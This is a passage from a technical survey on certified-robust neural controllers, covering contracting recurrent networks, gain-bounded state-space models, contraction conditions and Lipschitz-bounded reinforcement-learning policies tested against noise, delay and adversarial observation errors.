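and reads off E = (H₁₁ + H₂₂)/2, A = E⁻¹H₂₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹B̂₁. As in a REN, E can also include any skew-symmetric matrix.

Suppose the model has one state, XᵀX + εI has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), C₁ = 0.6 and B̂₁ = 0.4. Then H₁₁ = 1.36 and H₂₂ = 1.16, which gives E = 1.26, A ≈ 0.635 and B₁ ≈ 0.317. The slope of φ can range from −1 to 1, so the slope of the state map lies between 0.444 and 0.825. If training makes C₁ and B̂₁ ten times larger, E rises to 27 and the slope of the state map still stays between −0.86 and 0.92. In general, E exceeds (C₁² + B̂₁²)/2, which is at least |C₁B̂₁|, so larger weights cannot destabilize the loop. They do shrink A, to 0.03 in this example, so the state keeps little linear memory.

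An R2DN with a feedforward φ is still a REN, with the weight matrices of φ placed just below the diagonal of D₁₁, but training can now produce networks with this structure while keeping the certificate. They also need fewer weights, because connecting k neurons to one another takes about k² weights, whereas dividing them among L layers takes about k²/L. With ten layers, the same number of weights supports about three times as many neurons.

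### Why the small-gain condition costs less than it seems to

Small-gain conditions are often conservative because they don't account for how signals combine around a loop. Suppose the linear part multiplies channel 2's signal by 4 when passing it to channel 1, and channel 1's signal by 0.05 when passing it to channel 2. The linear part's gain is 4, so the system fails the condition, although a full loop multiplies a signal by at most 0.2. Measuring channel 2 in units nine times smaller changes the two factors to 0.44 and 0.45, and the system passes. If the nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, the change of units does not affect its Lipschitz bound.

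An engineer analysing a fixed system has to search for such a rescaling separately. Training an R2DN adjusts the linear part and φ together, so their weights can absorb any rescaling. Barbara and colleagues show that this works for general invertible matrices as well as for changes of units. The condition therefore excludes only loops whose gain no such rescaling can bring below 1.

To prescribe a gain γ for the whole model, Barbara and colleagues also set D₂₂ = 0, which removes the direct linear path from the current input to the current output. The only other requirement on the direct terms is that D₁₂ and D₂₁ each have a spectral norm below √γ, which a Cayley transform can guarantee. The input can still reach the output immediately through D₁₂, φ and D₂₁, and the gain along that path is below √γ·√γ = γ. Barbara and colleagues warn that losing D₂₂ may limit the model when γ is small. A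 REN does not require D₂₂ = 0.

### Speed and accuracy against RENs

Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs built from sandwich layers with acyclic RENs of similar size on five tasks, using an NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPU. Three tasks came from the original REN work: the F-16 vibration data, estimating the state of a reaction–diffusion process, and feedback control of a linear plant. In the other two, the network received an image one pixel at a time and classified it after the last pixel. The MNIST images had 784 pixels in a fixed scrambled order, and the CIFAR-10 images had 1,024. Times are per time step for the first three tasks and per image for the last two.

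| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up | R2DN's performance relative to REN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× | slightly worse |
| State estimation | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× | better |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× | similar |
| Scrambled MNIST | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× | similar |
| CIFAR-10 | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× | slightly worse |

On the image tasks, the REN's time per pixel was almost proportional to its number of neurons. It took 0.287 ms with 152 neurons on MNIST and 0.153 ms with 78 neurons on CIFAR-10. The R2DN used the same two-layer φ for both tasks and took about 0.0105 ms per pixel on each. The R2DN also trained faster, although the difference was smaller for state estimation, where the models only had to predict one step ahead.

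In a separate test, Barbara and colleagues measured how computation time grows with accuracy. They fitted one-state models of increasing size to a known nonlinear function and used the reciprocal of the test error as a measure of expressive power. As that measure rose, the time to compute gradients grew about 5.5 times as steeply for RENs as for R2DNs.

These results favour R2DNs for training and for controllers that run on a GPU. Small robots often have only a CPU, where computing neurons in sequence is much less wasteful, so the speed-up there is probably smaller. All the models in the comparison were contracting, but none had a prescribed gain, so the experiments do not measure what is lost by omitting D₂₂. The number of weights in the linear part still grows with n². Barbara and colleagues suggest a low-rank X or many small linear systems in parallel, but have not tested either in detail.

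### State-space models with a prescribed gain

An R2DN still has to process a sequence one step at a time, because each new state depends on a nonlinear function of the previous one. *Structured state-space models* avoid this by keeping the state update linear. They stack layers, each a linear system followed by a memoryless nonlinear map. The map's output goes to the next layer and never back into the same layer's state.

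Linear memory allows a *parallel scan*. Two steps of x(t+1) = λx(t) + b(t) combine into x(t+2) = λ²x(t) + λb(t) + b(t+1), which has the same form. The computer can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, so a sequence of 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds of combining, then about ten more to fill in the intermediate states. With several state variables, λ becomes a matrix, and combining steps takes little computation if that matrix is diagonal.

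Ordinary state-space models have stable memory but no prescribed gain. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, add one. Each layer adds its output to its input, so if its linear system has gain γᵢ and its nonlinear map has Lipschitz bound ζᵢ, the layer's gain is at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ. Matrices E and H at the two ends convert the input and output dimensions. The gain of the whole model is therefore at most

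‖H‖‖E‖(1 + γ₁ζ₁)(1 + γ₂ζ₂)…(1 + γᵣζᵣ),

and the parameterization scales H so that this product equals the prescribed γ. With three layers and γᵢζᵢ = 1, the layers contribute a factor of 8. The actual gain can be well below γ, since the layers may not reach their worst cases on the same signal.

Massai and colleagues state the guarantee for single runs that start from a zero state, but each factor in the product also bounds the difference between two runs, so the same γ bounds the incremental gain.

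The linear systems have two parameterizations. The *dense* version can represent almost every square linear system that satisfies the bound, but its full state matrix rules out an efficient parallel scan. The *diagonal* version uses eigenvalues of the form exp(−exp(μ) + i·exp(θ)), whose magnitude is below 1 for any μ, and scales down the input and output weights until an LMI for the gain holds. Because it computes the certificate matrix P from the eigenvalues instead of learning it, this version excludes some systems that satisfy the bound.

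Massai and colleagues trained the dense and diagonal versions to imitate a random linear system with eight inputs and outputs and a gain of 3, under prescribed bounds from 1 to 12. The dense version had a much lower error at every bound. It recovered the gain of 3 when the bound was moderately above 3. When the bound was exactly 3, its gain stayed slightly lower because the parameterization becomes numerically delicate at the limit. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even when the bound was much looser. This disadvantage may be smaller in complete models, because their nonlinear maps can compensate for a weak linear part.

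The speed advantage also depends on whether the controller is being trained or operated. In operation, it receives one measurement at a time, so there is no sequence to scan in parallel, although a diagonal matrix still keeps the computation per update small. For training, *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) points out that large savings require a plant whose simulation can also run in parallel, such as a linear one.

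In a simulation, Zakwan and colleagues used a three-layer diagonal model with a gain bound of 1/18.57 to steer four wheeled robots past obstacles and one another. The robots reached their goals without collisions, and the bound caused no appreciable loss of performance. The stability guarantee assumes that the robots have a gain of about 18.57. But in the stated equations, a brief push displaces a robot permanently, so the robots have no finite gain over unlimited time. The guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, such as an existing controller that returns each robot to its goal.

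Barbara and colleagues note that gain-bounded state-space models have not yet been tested at scale. They also cite evidence that small nonlinear recurrent models can solve some memory tasks that large linear ones cannot.

### Continuous time, and what discretization does

Some networks describe the rate of change of the state, ẋ = f(x, u), instead of the next state. Gokhale and colleagues point out that analogue circuits can run such networks quickly and with little power. *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) extends RENs to this setting. For the linear part, the contraction condition replaces the decrease over one step, P − AᵀPA, with the rate of decrease, −AᵀP − PA. Subtracting 2cP from that block guarantees that differences shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct).

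A digital controller has to advance the equation in steps, and the guarantee may not survive. Consider one relu neuron with

ẋ = −x + φ(−5x + u).

The slope of the right side, f(x, u), lies between −6 and −1, so two runs with the same input converge at a rate of at least 1. The simplest numerical method, forward Euler, adds h·f(x, u) to the state at each step of length h. This multiplies the difference between two runs by a factor between 1 − 6h and 1 − h, so the difference is sure to shrink only if h is below 1/3. With h = 0.5, it can double in size at each step. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2025) likewise guarantees contraction only for a sufficiently small step.

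A gain bound can fail in the same way. The system ẋ = −x + u with output x has a gain of 1, but forward Euler with h = 1.5 turns it into x(t+h) = −0.5x(t) + 1.5u(t), whose gain is 3. Zakwan and colleagues note that a method based on *discrete gradients* preserves the gain. However, it requires solving an implicit equation at each step, which R2DNs were designed to avoid.

### The sharper conditions of April 2026

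The neuron above is a small *firing-rate network*, whose general form is ẋ = −x + φ(Wx + Bu). A *Hopfield network* applies the weights after the activation instead: ẋ = −x + Wφ(x) + Bu. Gokhale and colleagues derived contraction conditions for both kinds of network in continuous and discrete time, for activations with slopes between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W satisfies a firing-rate condition exactly when its transpose satisfies the corresponding Hopfield condition.

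Their comparison shows that the allowed weights depend on both the time domain and the activation's slope range. Every W that passes a discrete-time test also passes the continuous-time one, but the converse is false. With W = −5, the neuron above contracts in continuous time, while its discrete counterpart x(t+1) = φ(−5x(t) + u(t)) does not. Relu and tanh never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1 rather than between −1 and 1. In continuous time, the condition for slopes between 0 and 1 allows a single neuron any weight below 1, however negative, whereas the condition for slopes between −1 and 1 allows only weights between −1 and 1.

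For this most permissive case, Gokhale and colleagues parameterize all permitted matrices as

W = 2√(1−c) Q^(−1/2)SP^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P,

where c is the contraction rate, P is positive definite, Q is diagonal and positive, and S has a spectral norm of at most 1. When W is symmetric, the condition gives the best contraction rate already known for such networks. But it still requires one P for the whole state space. The matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0) fails for every P, although an older test guarantees that the network settles at a unique equilibrium for each constant input.

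They tested implicit layers whose W and bias depended on the input image. On CIFAR-10, a model with 134,000 parameters scored 78.3 per cent, against 74.0 per cent for an earlier equilibrium network, monDEQ, with 172,000. With augmented training images, the same model scored 82.3 per cent and a monDEQ with 854,000 parameters scored 82.0. On MNIST, the gap was smaller, at 99.3 against 99.1 per cent. Such layers are only locally Lipschitz, so the scores do not show how accurate a model with a fixed sensitivity bound could be.

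A contracting model cannot act as an integrator, so Gokhale and colleagues add one outside the network to make a plant modelled by a contracting firing-rate network follow a constant reference. They choose the integrator's gain with a linear matrix inequality, and their theorem requires the integrator to be slow enough. The controller worked in simulation on a two-tank system modelled with eight tanh neurons. The design assumes that the activation's slope has a positive lower bound, which is true of tanh only over a bounded range of inputs.

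### Measuring distance by sums or by the largest entry

The contraction conditions so far use Euclidean distance, possibly weighted by P. Other distances give tests that take less computation. The *1-norm* of a difference is the sum of its entries' absolute values, and the *∞-norm* is the largest absolute value. For ẋ = Ax, differences shrink at rate c in the ∞-norm if, in every row of A, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries is at most −c. The 1-norm test applies the same condition to columns. For the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (2, −4), both row sums are −2, so the ∞-norm rate is 2. The column sums are −1 and −3, so the 1-norm rate is 1.

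A nonlinear system has to pass this test at every state. For firing-rate and Hopfield networks, Davydov and colleagues reduce it to a single calculation. They replace the off-diagonal entries of W with their absolute values and compute a, the largest real part of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. If a is below 1, the network contracts at rate 1 − max(a, 0) in a suitably weighted norm, under mild conditions on the connections and activations. Removing neurons or connections preserves contraction, which is useful when shrinking a trained network.

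Taking absolute values discards information about negative feedback. If W has rows (0, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0), then a = 1.5 and the network fails the test, but it still contracts in Euclidean distance at a rate of 0.25.

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, turn the row and column tests into a direct parameterization. They prove that a Lipschitz system ẋ = f(x) never increases distances in one of these norms if and only if

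f(x) = −γx + g(x)

for some function g whose Lipschitz bound in that norm is at most γ. A designer can therefore train any network g, bound it by multiplying its layers' norms, and set γ to the result. Each norm requires only row or column sums, which take about d² operations for a matrix of width d. That is comparable to running the network, while spectral norms take about d³ operations and semidefinite programs about d^3.5. The theorem guarantees only that distances do not grow, but adding a further decay term −cx makes them shrink at rate c.

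The condition limits how a model can oscillate. Kuang and Lin prove that a two-state linear system with eigenvalues α ± βi satisfies it in some weighted 1- or ∞-norm only if |β| ≤ −α. An oscillation must then lose more than 99.8 per cent of its amplitude in each cycle. A lightly damped pendulum or a resonating aircraft wing loses far less, although both are stable. Whether larger systems face a similar limit is an open problem. The experiments are also small. One fitted a flow in the plane to 20 pairs of start and end points, and the other learned a four-node model of opinion formation from 100 pairs.

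### Making a trained model smaller

Another way to save computation is to reduce a model after training. The projection method that Shakib developed for RENs also applies to R2DNs, because both contain a linear part with a learned certificate P. The matrix VᵀPV, where the columns of V span the retained subspace, certifies the reduced model's contraction and gain bound.

In Shakib's tests with 1 to 50 states, output errors were typically only a few per cent. Adding states did not always reduce the error, because the algorithm improves the linear part in isolation, which does not guarantee a better nonlinear model. The result also depends on where the algorithm starts, so he ran it from ten random starting points for each model size and kept the model whose linear part had the smallest error. For an acyclic REN on a GPU, the time saved is probably modest, since the neurons still run in sequence.

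The table compares the main options. For continuous-time models, it gives the computation needed to evaluate f once, but a numerical method may need several evaluations between measurements.

| Model | Property guaranteed | Cost per step | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic REN | Contraction; optional gain bound or other incremental IQC | Neurons computed one after another | F-16 vibration, state estimation, control, image sequences |
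| R2DN | Contraction; optional gain bound if D₂₂ = 0 | One pass through φ and a few matrix products | Same five tasks as the acyclic REN |
| State-space model, dense | Gain bound | Full matrix product in each layer | Linear system identification |
| State-space model, diagonal | Gain bound, with some valid systems excluded | One multiplication per state in each layer's memory; parallel over time for known inputs | Linear system identification, four simulated robots |
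| Firing-rate network | Contraction in continuous time | One matrix product and activation | Two-tank control; image classification as an implicit layer |
| Network with 1- or ∞-norm bound | Distances never grow in continuous time | One pass through g | Planar flow, four-node opinion model |
| Reduced REN | Same contraction rate and gain bound as the original | Smaller linear part, same neurons | Random REN with 100 states |

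## What a bounded policy gains against noise, delay and attack

The simplest way to use a bounded network as a controller is to train it by *reinforcement learning* without a model of the plant. The policy acts on the plant or a simulation of it and receives a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The designer fixes γ before training, so a measurement error of at most ε changes the action by at most γε.

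The bound certifies only how much a measurement error can change the action in a single step. What happens to the error after that depends on the closed loop. Take the scalar plant x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t) with the policy u = −5x. If every measurement is off by at most ε, the state ends up at most 0.5ε/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71ε from where it would have been. With the motor reversed, as in the earlier example, the effect of even a single error grows by 30 per cent per step. The bound also does not show whether the original action was good, so it guarantees neither reward nor safety.

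A delay can be treated as a measurement error. With a delay of d, the policy receives x(t − d) instead of x(t), so its action is off by at most γ times the distance the state has moved in the meantime. A small γ should therefore help against delay as well as noise, at least while the plant moves slowly.

### Swinging up a pendulum

In 2024, Barbara and colleagues tested this on the task of swinging up and balancing a simulated pendulum. The reward penalizes the squared angle from upright and, less heavily, speed and torque, and the torque cannot exceed 1 newton-metre in either direction. They compared ordinary networks with networks of sandwich layers that had a similar number of weights, training ten of each kind from different random starts. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary networks and reused them for the bounded ones, so the comparison does not favour the bounded policies.

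Without disturbances, the total reward was −153 for the unconstrained policy and −157 for a bounded policy with γ = 4. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, only the bounded policy could hold the rod upright. The same was true under an *adversarial attack*, a sequence of measurement errors of at most 0.11 each, chosen to reduce the reward. Under this attack, the bounded policy oscillated slightly around the upright position.

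The attacker in this test knew both the plant and the policy and used gradient descent through the simulator. Gradient descent can miss the worst attack, so the result does not prove that the rod stays up under every attack of that size. The certificate does not prove this either. If one unit of network output is one newton-metre, γ = 4 lets an error of 0.11 change the torque by up to 0.44 newton-metres, almost half the maximum.

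Across the values of γ tested, robustness declined smoothly as the bound loosened. But γ = 3 was too tight, and those policies performed poorly even without disturbances.

### Why too small a bound loses reward

The best policy for this task is discontinuous. When the rod hangs down, swinging it up to the left may be as good as swinging it up to the right, and a tiny change of state determines which is better. The optimal torque jumps from −1 to 1 there. A Lipschitz policy must pass through every torque in between, including zero, which may be the worst choice. Moving from one extreme to the other takes a distance of at least 2/γ, which is 0.5 for γ = 4 and 0.67 for γ = 3. Throughout that band the torque is weaker than it should be. Barbara and colleagues attribute the poor results at γ = 3 to this.

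Small bounds cause a second problem with unstable plants, which can only be held by a policy with some minimum sensitivity. This probably matters here too, because the upright rod is unstable. Consider x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.1u(t). Under any memoryless policy with Lipschitz bound γ, each step multiplies the distance between two runs by at least 1.2 − 0.1γ. For γ below 2 this factor exceeds 1, so the runs separate however well the policy is trained.

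### Pong from images

The second experiment used the Atari game Pong, where the policy receives greyscale images and moves a paddle. The score is the difference in goals, which ranges from −21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and four bounded types, each at γ values of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100. They averaged the results over four training runs and 20 games.

The table shows a selection of the results. The observed sensitivity is a lower bound found by gradient ascent. The last three columns give the smallest disturbance that made the policy lose on average: uniform random noise, an attack limited in Euclidean norm, and an attack limited in ∞-norm, where the limit applies to each pixel separately. Policies that already lost without disturbances have no entry in these columns.

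| Layer | γ | Score | Observed sensitivity | Noise | Euclidean attack | ∞-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 738 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | −18.7 | 6.05 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 60 | 1.21 | 24.7 | 15.0 | 9.80 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 42.4 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 20 | −9.28 | 7.62 | – | – | – |
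| AOL | 100 | 8.85 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 8.99 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 20 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 23.1 | 129 | 1.36 |
| Cayley | 100 | 20.4 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 4.16 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 6.90 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 12.4 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

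Spectral normalization and AOL never produced a winning policy when γ was 20 or below. Their true sensitivity was far below the permitted value, which limited training to very smooth functions. Cayley and sandwich layers produced winning policies at every γ. The sandwich policy with γ = 10 scored about half a goal lower than the ordinary network but withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary network could.

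Low sensitivity alone does not explain why some policies were more robust than others. With γ = 100, the spectrally normalized and sandwich policies had almost the same observed sensitivity, about 42, but it took an attack twice as large to beat the sandwich policy. One likely reason is that the sandwich policy won its undisturbed games by a larger margin. At γ = 60, the spectrally normalized policy barely won its undisturbed games, and it lost to smaller disturbances of all three kinds than the ordinary network did. The Cayley policy with γ = 10 also came closer to its sensitivity bound than the sandwich policy did, but it was less robust. Barbara and colleagues think this is because sandwich layers can represent more functions under the same bound.

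A tight bound slowed training, so the γ = 5 policies may not have finished training. The attacks were also weaker than those on the pendulum because Pong is not differentiable. The attacker changed the network's output as much as possible at each step, without planning for the final score. Successful Euclidean attacks on the sandwich policy made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place and obscured the puck.

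### When the action cannot change at all

In Pong the network outputs a score for each move, so γ limits how far the scores shift. Whether the chosen move changes depends on the margin between the two highest scores, as with an image classifier. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses this margin to design a policy, SortRL, for errors limited in ∞-norm. Its score function has Lipschitz bound 1 in that norm, so an error of up to ε in each input moves each score by at most ε. The best move therefore stays the same while ε is below half the margin.

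Each neuron in the network adds a trained bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and forms a weighted sum. The weights are fixed at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, with ρ at least 0 and below 1. Taking absolute values and sorting don't increase the largest difference between corresponding entries of two input vectors, and the weights sum to at most 1, so the neuron's two outputs differ by no more than that largest difference.

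Such a network is hard to train by trial and error because its layers need an estimate of their average output, which drifts as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary policy first, record its decisions, and teach the bounded network to imitate them with a large margin. They report better robustness than earlier methods on classic control tasks and video games, especially against strong disturbances.

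For discrete actions, this can certify reward after all. If the margin exceeds 2ε at every state in a run without an attack, an attacker limited to ε cannot change the first action. The second state is then the same as before, so the second action is too, and so on to the end of the run. The total reward is therefore identical, provided the start and the external disturbances are the same. However, if the state varies continuously and the policy uses more than one action, the condition cannot hold everywhere. The margin falls to zero at the boundary where the preferred action changes, so a run that passes close to a boundary has no certificate.

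Nie and colleagues also derive a general limit on lost reward, but it is very loose. It equals √2(1 + δ/(1 − δ)²) times the largest one-step reward, times the square root of the greatest KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the action probabilities with and without the error. The discount factor δ gives later rewards less weight. For δ = 0.99, the first factor is about 14,000, but no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest one-step reward. The limit is therefore informative only if the greatest KL divergence is below about 0.0002.

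Similar certificates exist for policies that learn from demonstrations. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) controls the ∞-norm of the weight matrices to keep such a policy's sensitivity to state errors of limited size within a chosen bound.

### The same γ in different norms and units

A value of γ is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. If each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the change has size 0.01 in the ∞-norm and size 1 in the Euclidean norm. A policy with γ = 10 may therefore change its output by up to 0.1 if the bound uses the ∞-norm, and by up to 10 if it uses the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean bound implies a bound for input changes measured in the ∞-norm, but that bound is larger by a factor of √d for d inputs. The factor is 100 for this image and about 1.4 for a pendulum with two measurements.

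In Pong, the sandwich policy with γ = 10 withstood Euclidean attacks over 10 times as large as the ordinary network could, ∞-norm attacks 5.5 times as large and random noise 1.9 times as large. The gain was largest in the Euclidean norm, which is also the norm its certificate uses. If each sensor has its own maximum error, an ∞-norm bound fits the problem better.

Units matter just as much, since a bound of 4 per radian is a bound of 0.07 per degree. Robot policies often divide each measurement by its standard deviation first, which changes the bound in physical units separately for every sensor. If the angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians and the angular velocity has one of 2 radians per second, γ = 4 permits 40 units of output per radian but 2 per radian per second. A measurement that hardly varied in training can end up with a very weak bound. If the standard deviations are updated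 during training, the bounds in physical units change too, even though γ stays the same.

The output has units too. Walking robots often use a policy that sets target joint angles, which a simple inner controller converts to torques. If that controller applies 100 newton-metres per radian, a permitted change of 0.05 radians in the target makes the torque jump by 5 newton-metres.

A single γ restricts useful responses as well as harmful ones. A humanoid's policy takes both the commanded walking speed and noisy joint sensor readings as input, and it should react strongly to the command. One remedy is to choose a matrix M and use π(x) = g(Mx) with a 1-Lipschitz network g. Then |π(a) − π(b)| ≤ |M(a − b)|, so M sets a separate limit for each direction of input change. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoids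 typically used the same limit in all directions.

### Bounds that vary with the state

The pendulum policy needs a steep slope near its decision boundaries and hardly any elsewhere. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues more generally that one global constant cannot suit every region and may exclude the optimal policy.

Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, attribute *action fluctuation*, in which successive actions differ sharply although the state has hardly changed, to high Lipschitz constants. These fluctuations wear out the machinery. To reduce them, they normalize the network by its gradient and let its Lipschitz constant adapt. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the same normalization to walking and adds a second network that adjusts the local constant.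 The drawback is that training determines how sensitive the policy is in each region, so there is no guaranteed worst-case sensitivity in advance unless the designer also caps the local constant.

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the successor to LipsNet, treats sensor noise as a separate cause of fluctuation. A trainable filter suppresses the frequencies in the measurements that carry mostly noise, then a second layer, trained with a penalty on its slope, computes the action. The network achieved the best noise robustness and smoothness in the paper's simulated and real-world comparisons. But the penalty encourages a low Lipschitz constant and does not guarantee one. Filters that remove fast variations also usually delay the signal, which matters if the loop is already sensitive to delay.

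### Smoothness penalties on walking robots

Most of the hardware evidence comes from penalties of this kind. Simulated motors respond perfectly, so policies trained in simulation tend to switch between extremes faster than real motors can follow. In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) start with a hard constraint that the norm of the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the state s must never exceed K, where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. Finding the maximum over all states is intractable, so they replace it with an average over states visited in training. They then turn the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight, which no longer includes K.

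No bound remains after these steps. A slope of 100 at one state in a million adds only 0.01 to the average squared slope. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its mean action, as is common in training, the average penalty equals the sum of the mean action's squared slopes, divided by σ², so training can lower the penalty by making the policy either smoother or noisier.

The penalty still works well in practice. In simulation it reduced action jitter from 42.2 to 3.2, while the task return fell from 28.9 to 26.0. Hand-designed smoothness rewards gave a jitter of 5.7 and a return of 26.6. Chen and colleagues ran their policies on four real humanoids without further training, and the robots walked over irregular ground and recovered from pushes. Spectral normalization, which unlike the penalty gives a bound, has since performed about as well on a real humanoid while using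 much less GPU memory. It may therefore still be suitable where a looser bound is enough, even though it failed in Pong at small γ.

Other penalties serve the same purpose as the gradient penalty, and *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) found that hybrids of existing methods did better than those methods alone. The gradient penalty is still used, for example in the humanoid controller *DAMP* (2026).

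A more recent comparison is less favourable to it. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, trained several policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation. Their own method, DeCap, limits physical quantities such as joint acceleration and torque, tightly for the arms and loosely for the legs. During training, an episode may end early once a quantity passes 70 per cent of its limit, and the policy then forfeits the remaining reward. The action rate in the table measures how fast the commands change, so lower is smoother.

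| Method | Action rate, upper body | Action rate, lower body | Return for following commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothness reward | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.76 | 8.75 | 30.7 |
| Stronger smoothness reward | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

The gradient penalty had the lowest return in this comparison, and the legs moved much less smoothly with it than with a well-chosen reward, although no method had a lower error in walking speed. The comparison used an adapted version of the penalty, whose results depend on the chosen weight, so it does not show which method is better in general.

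Panchal and colleagues did not run the gradient-penalty policy on the real robot. In the real-robot tests, the upper body's action rate was 0.10 with DeCap and 0.25 with the stronger smoothness reward. When the robot held a 1.2-kilogram weight, which training had not included, DeCap completed every run unaided, while an operator had to step in during the baseline runs. DeCap's limits are not certified either, and in simulation the policy exceeded its joint-acceleration limits in 0.10 per cent of time steps for the upper body and 0.16 per cent for the lower body.

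## Certifying the closed loop from the controller's bound

The bounds and penalties tested on the pendulum, in Pong and on walking robots used no model of the plant, so they could not show that a closed loop is stable. If the plant is contracting and the designer knows a single number describing it, its incremental gain, then a bound on the policy can certify that the closed loop is stable.

### The small-gain theorem

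Let γ₁ be the plant's incremental gain from control inputs to measurements, and γ₂ the policy's incremental gain from measurements to control inputs. Assume that at least one of these systems responds with a delay, so that no signal depends instantly on itself. By the *incremental small-gain theorem*, the closed loop is contracting if both systems are contracting and γ₁γ₂ < 1.

The proof builds on the inequality that certified the gain of the scalar system. For the plant, some weighted squared distance V₁ between the states of two runs satisfies

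V₁(t+1) ≤ V₁(t) + γ₁²|Δu(t)|² − |Δy(t)|².

For the policy, a distance V₂ satisfies the same inequality with γ₂ in place of γ₁ and with Δu and Δy exchanged. Add μ times the policy's inequality to the plant's. In one step, the combined distance V₁ + μV₂ then grows by at most

(γ₁² − μ)|Δu|² + (μγ₂² − 1)|Δy|².

Both coefficients are negative if μ lies between γ₁² and 1/γ₂². Such a μ exists exactly when γ₁γ₂ < 1, and the combined distance then never grows. Stable linear plants and gain-bounded RENs satisfy a slightly stricter inequality, in which a factor below 1 multiplies V(t), so for them the combined distance contracts, shrinking by at least that factor at every step.

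The theorem also limits the effect of disturbances. If two runs start from the same states but a disturbance added to the control input differs by Δd, then ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ₁(‖Δu‖ + ‖Δd‖) and ‖Δu‖ ≤ γ₂‖Δy‖. Together these give

‖Δy‖ ≤ γ₁/(1 − γ₁γ₂) · ‖Δd‖.

For the scalar plant x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t), whose gain is 0.5, the theorem justifies the earlier limit of 2 on a contracting policy's bound, however many neurons and states the policy has. The disturbance bound grows near the limit, from 1 at γ₂ = 1 to 10 at γ₂ = 1.9.

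No test that uses only the two gains could allow a larger controller gain, because the policy u = 2y, with a gain of exactly 2, produces x(t+1) = x(t), so an initial difference never shrinks. The policy u = 1.9y produces x(t+1) = 0.99x(t), and a disturbance at the input reaches the output ten times larger.

### Stable loops that fail the test

The small-gain test can be far too strict for a particular policy. Static feedback u = −ky gives x(t+1) = (0.8 − 0.1k)x(t), which is stable for every k between −2 and 18, but the test accepts only k between −2 and 2, a fifth of that range.

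The difference comes from sign and timing, which a gain does not measure. The plant multiplies a constant input by 0.5, but an input that alternates between 1 and −1 by only 1/18. Positive feedback (k below 0) reinforces slow signals and becomes unstable when k reaches −1/0.5 = −2. Negative feedback counteracts slow signals but reinforces the alternating one, and becomes unstable only when k reaches 18.

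However, the policies that fail the test are also more fragile. If the measurement arrives one step late, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.1kx(t−1), which is stable only for k between −2 and 10, so u = −17y now makes it diverge. A policy with a bound below 2 keeps the loop stable under any constant delay, because delaying a signal does not make it larger. It also does so if the motor is reversed, because the plant's gain is still 0.5, or if the motor clips large commands, because clipping never increases the difference between two commands. A designer who knows little about the plant may want this kind of certificate.

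### Unstable plants need a minimum of feedback

The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) has the opposite problem, because its controller's gain can be too small. With u = −ky and y = x, the state is multiplied by 1.2 − k at each step, so the loop is stable only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. As with the earlier unstable plant, a memoryless policy cannot make two runs converge if its Lipschitz bound is too small, which here means 0.2 or less. A stable linear policy with memory also leaves the loop unstable if its gain is below 0.2.

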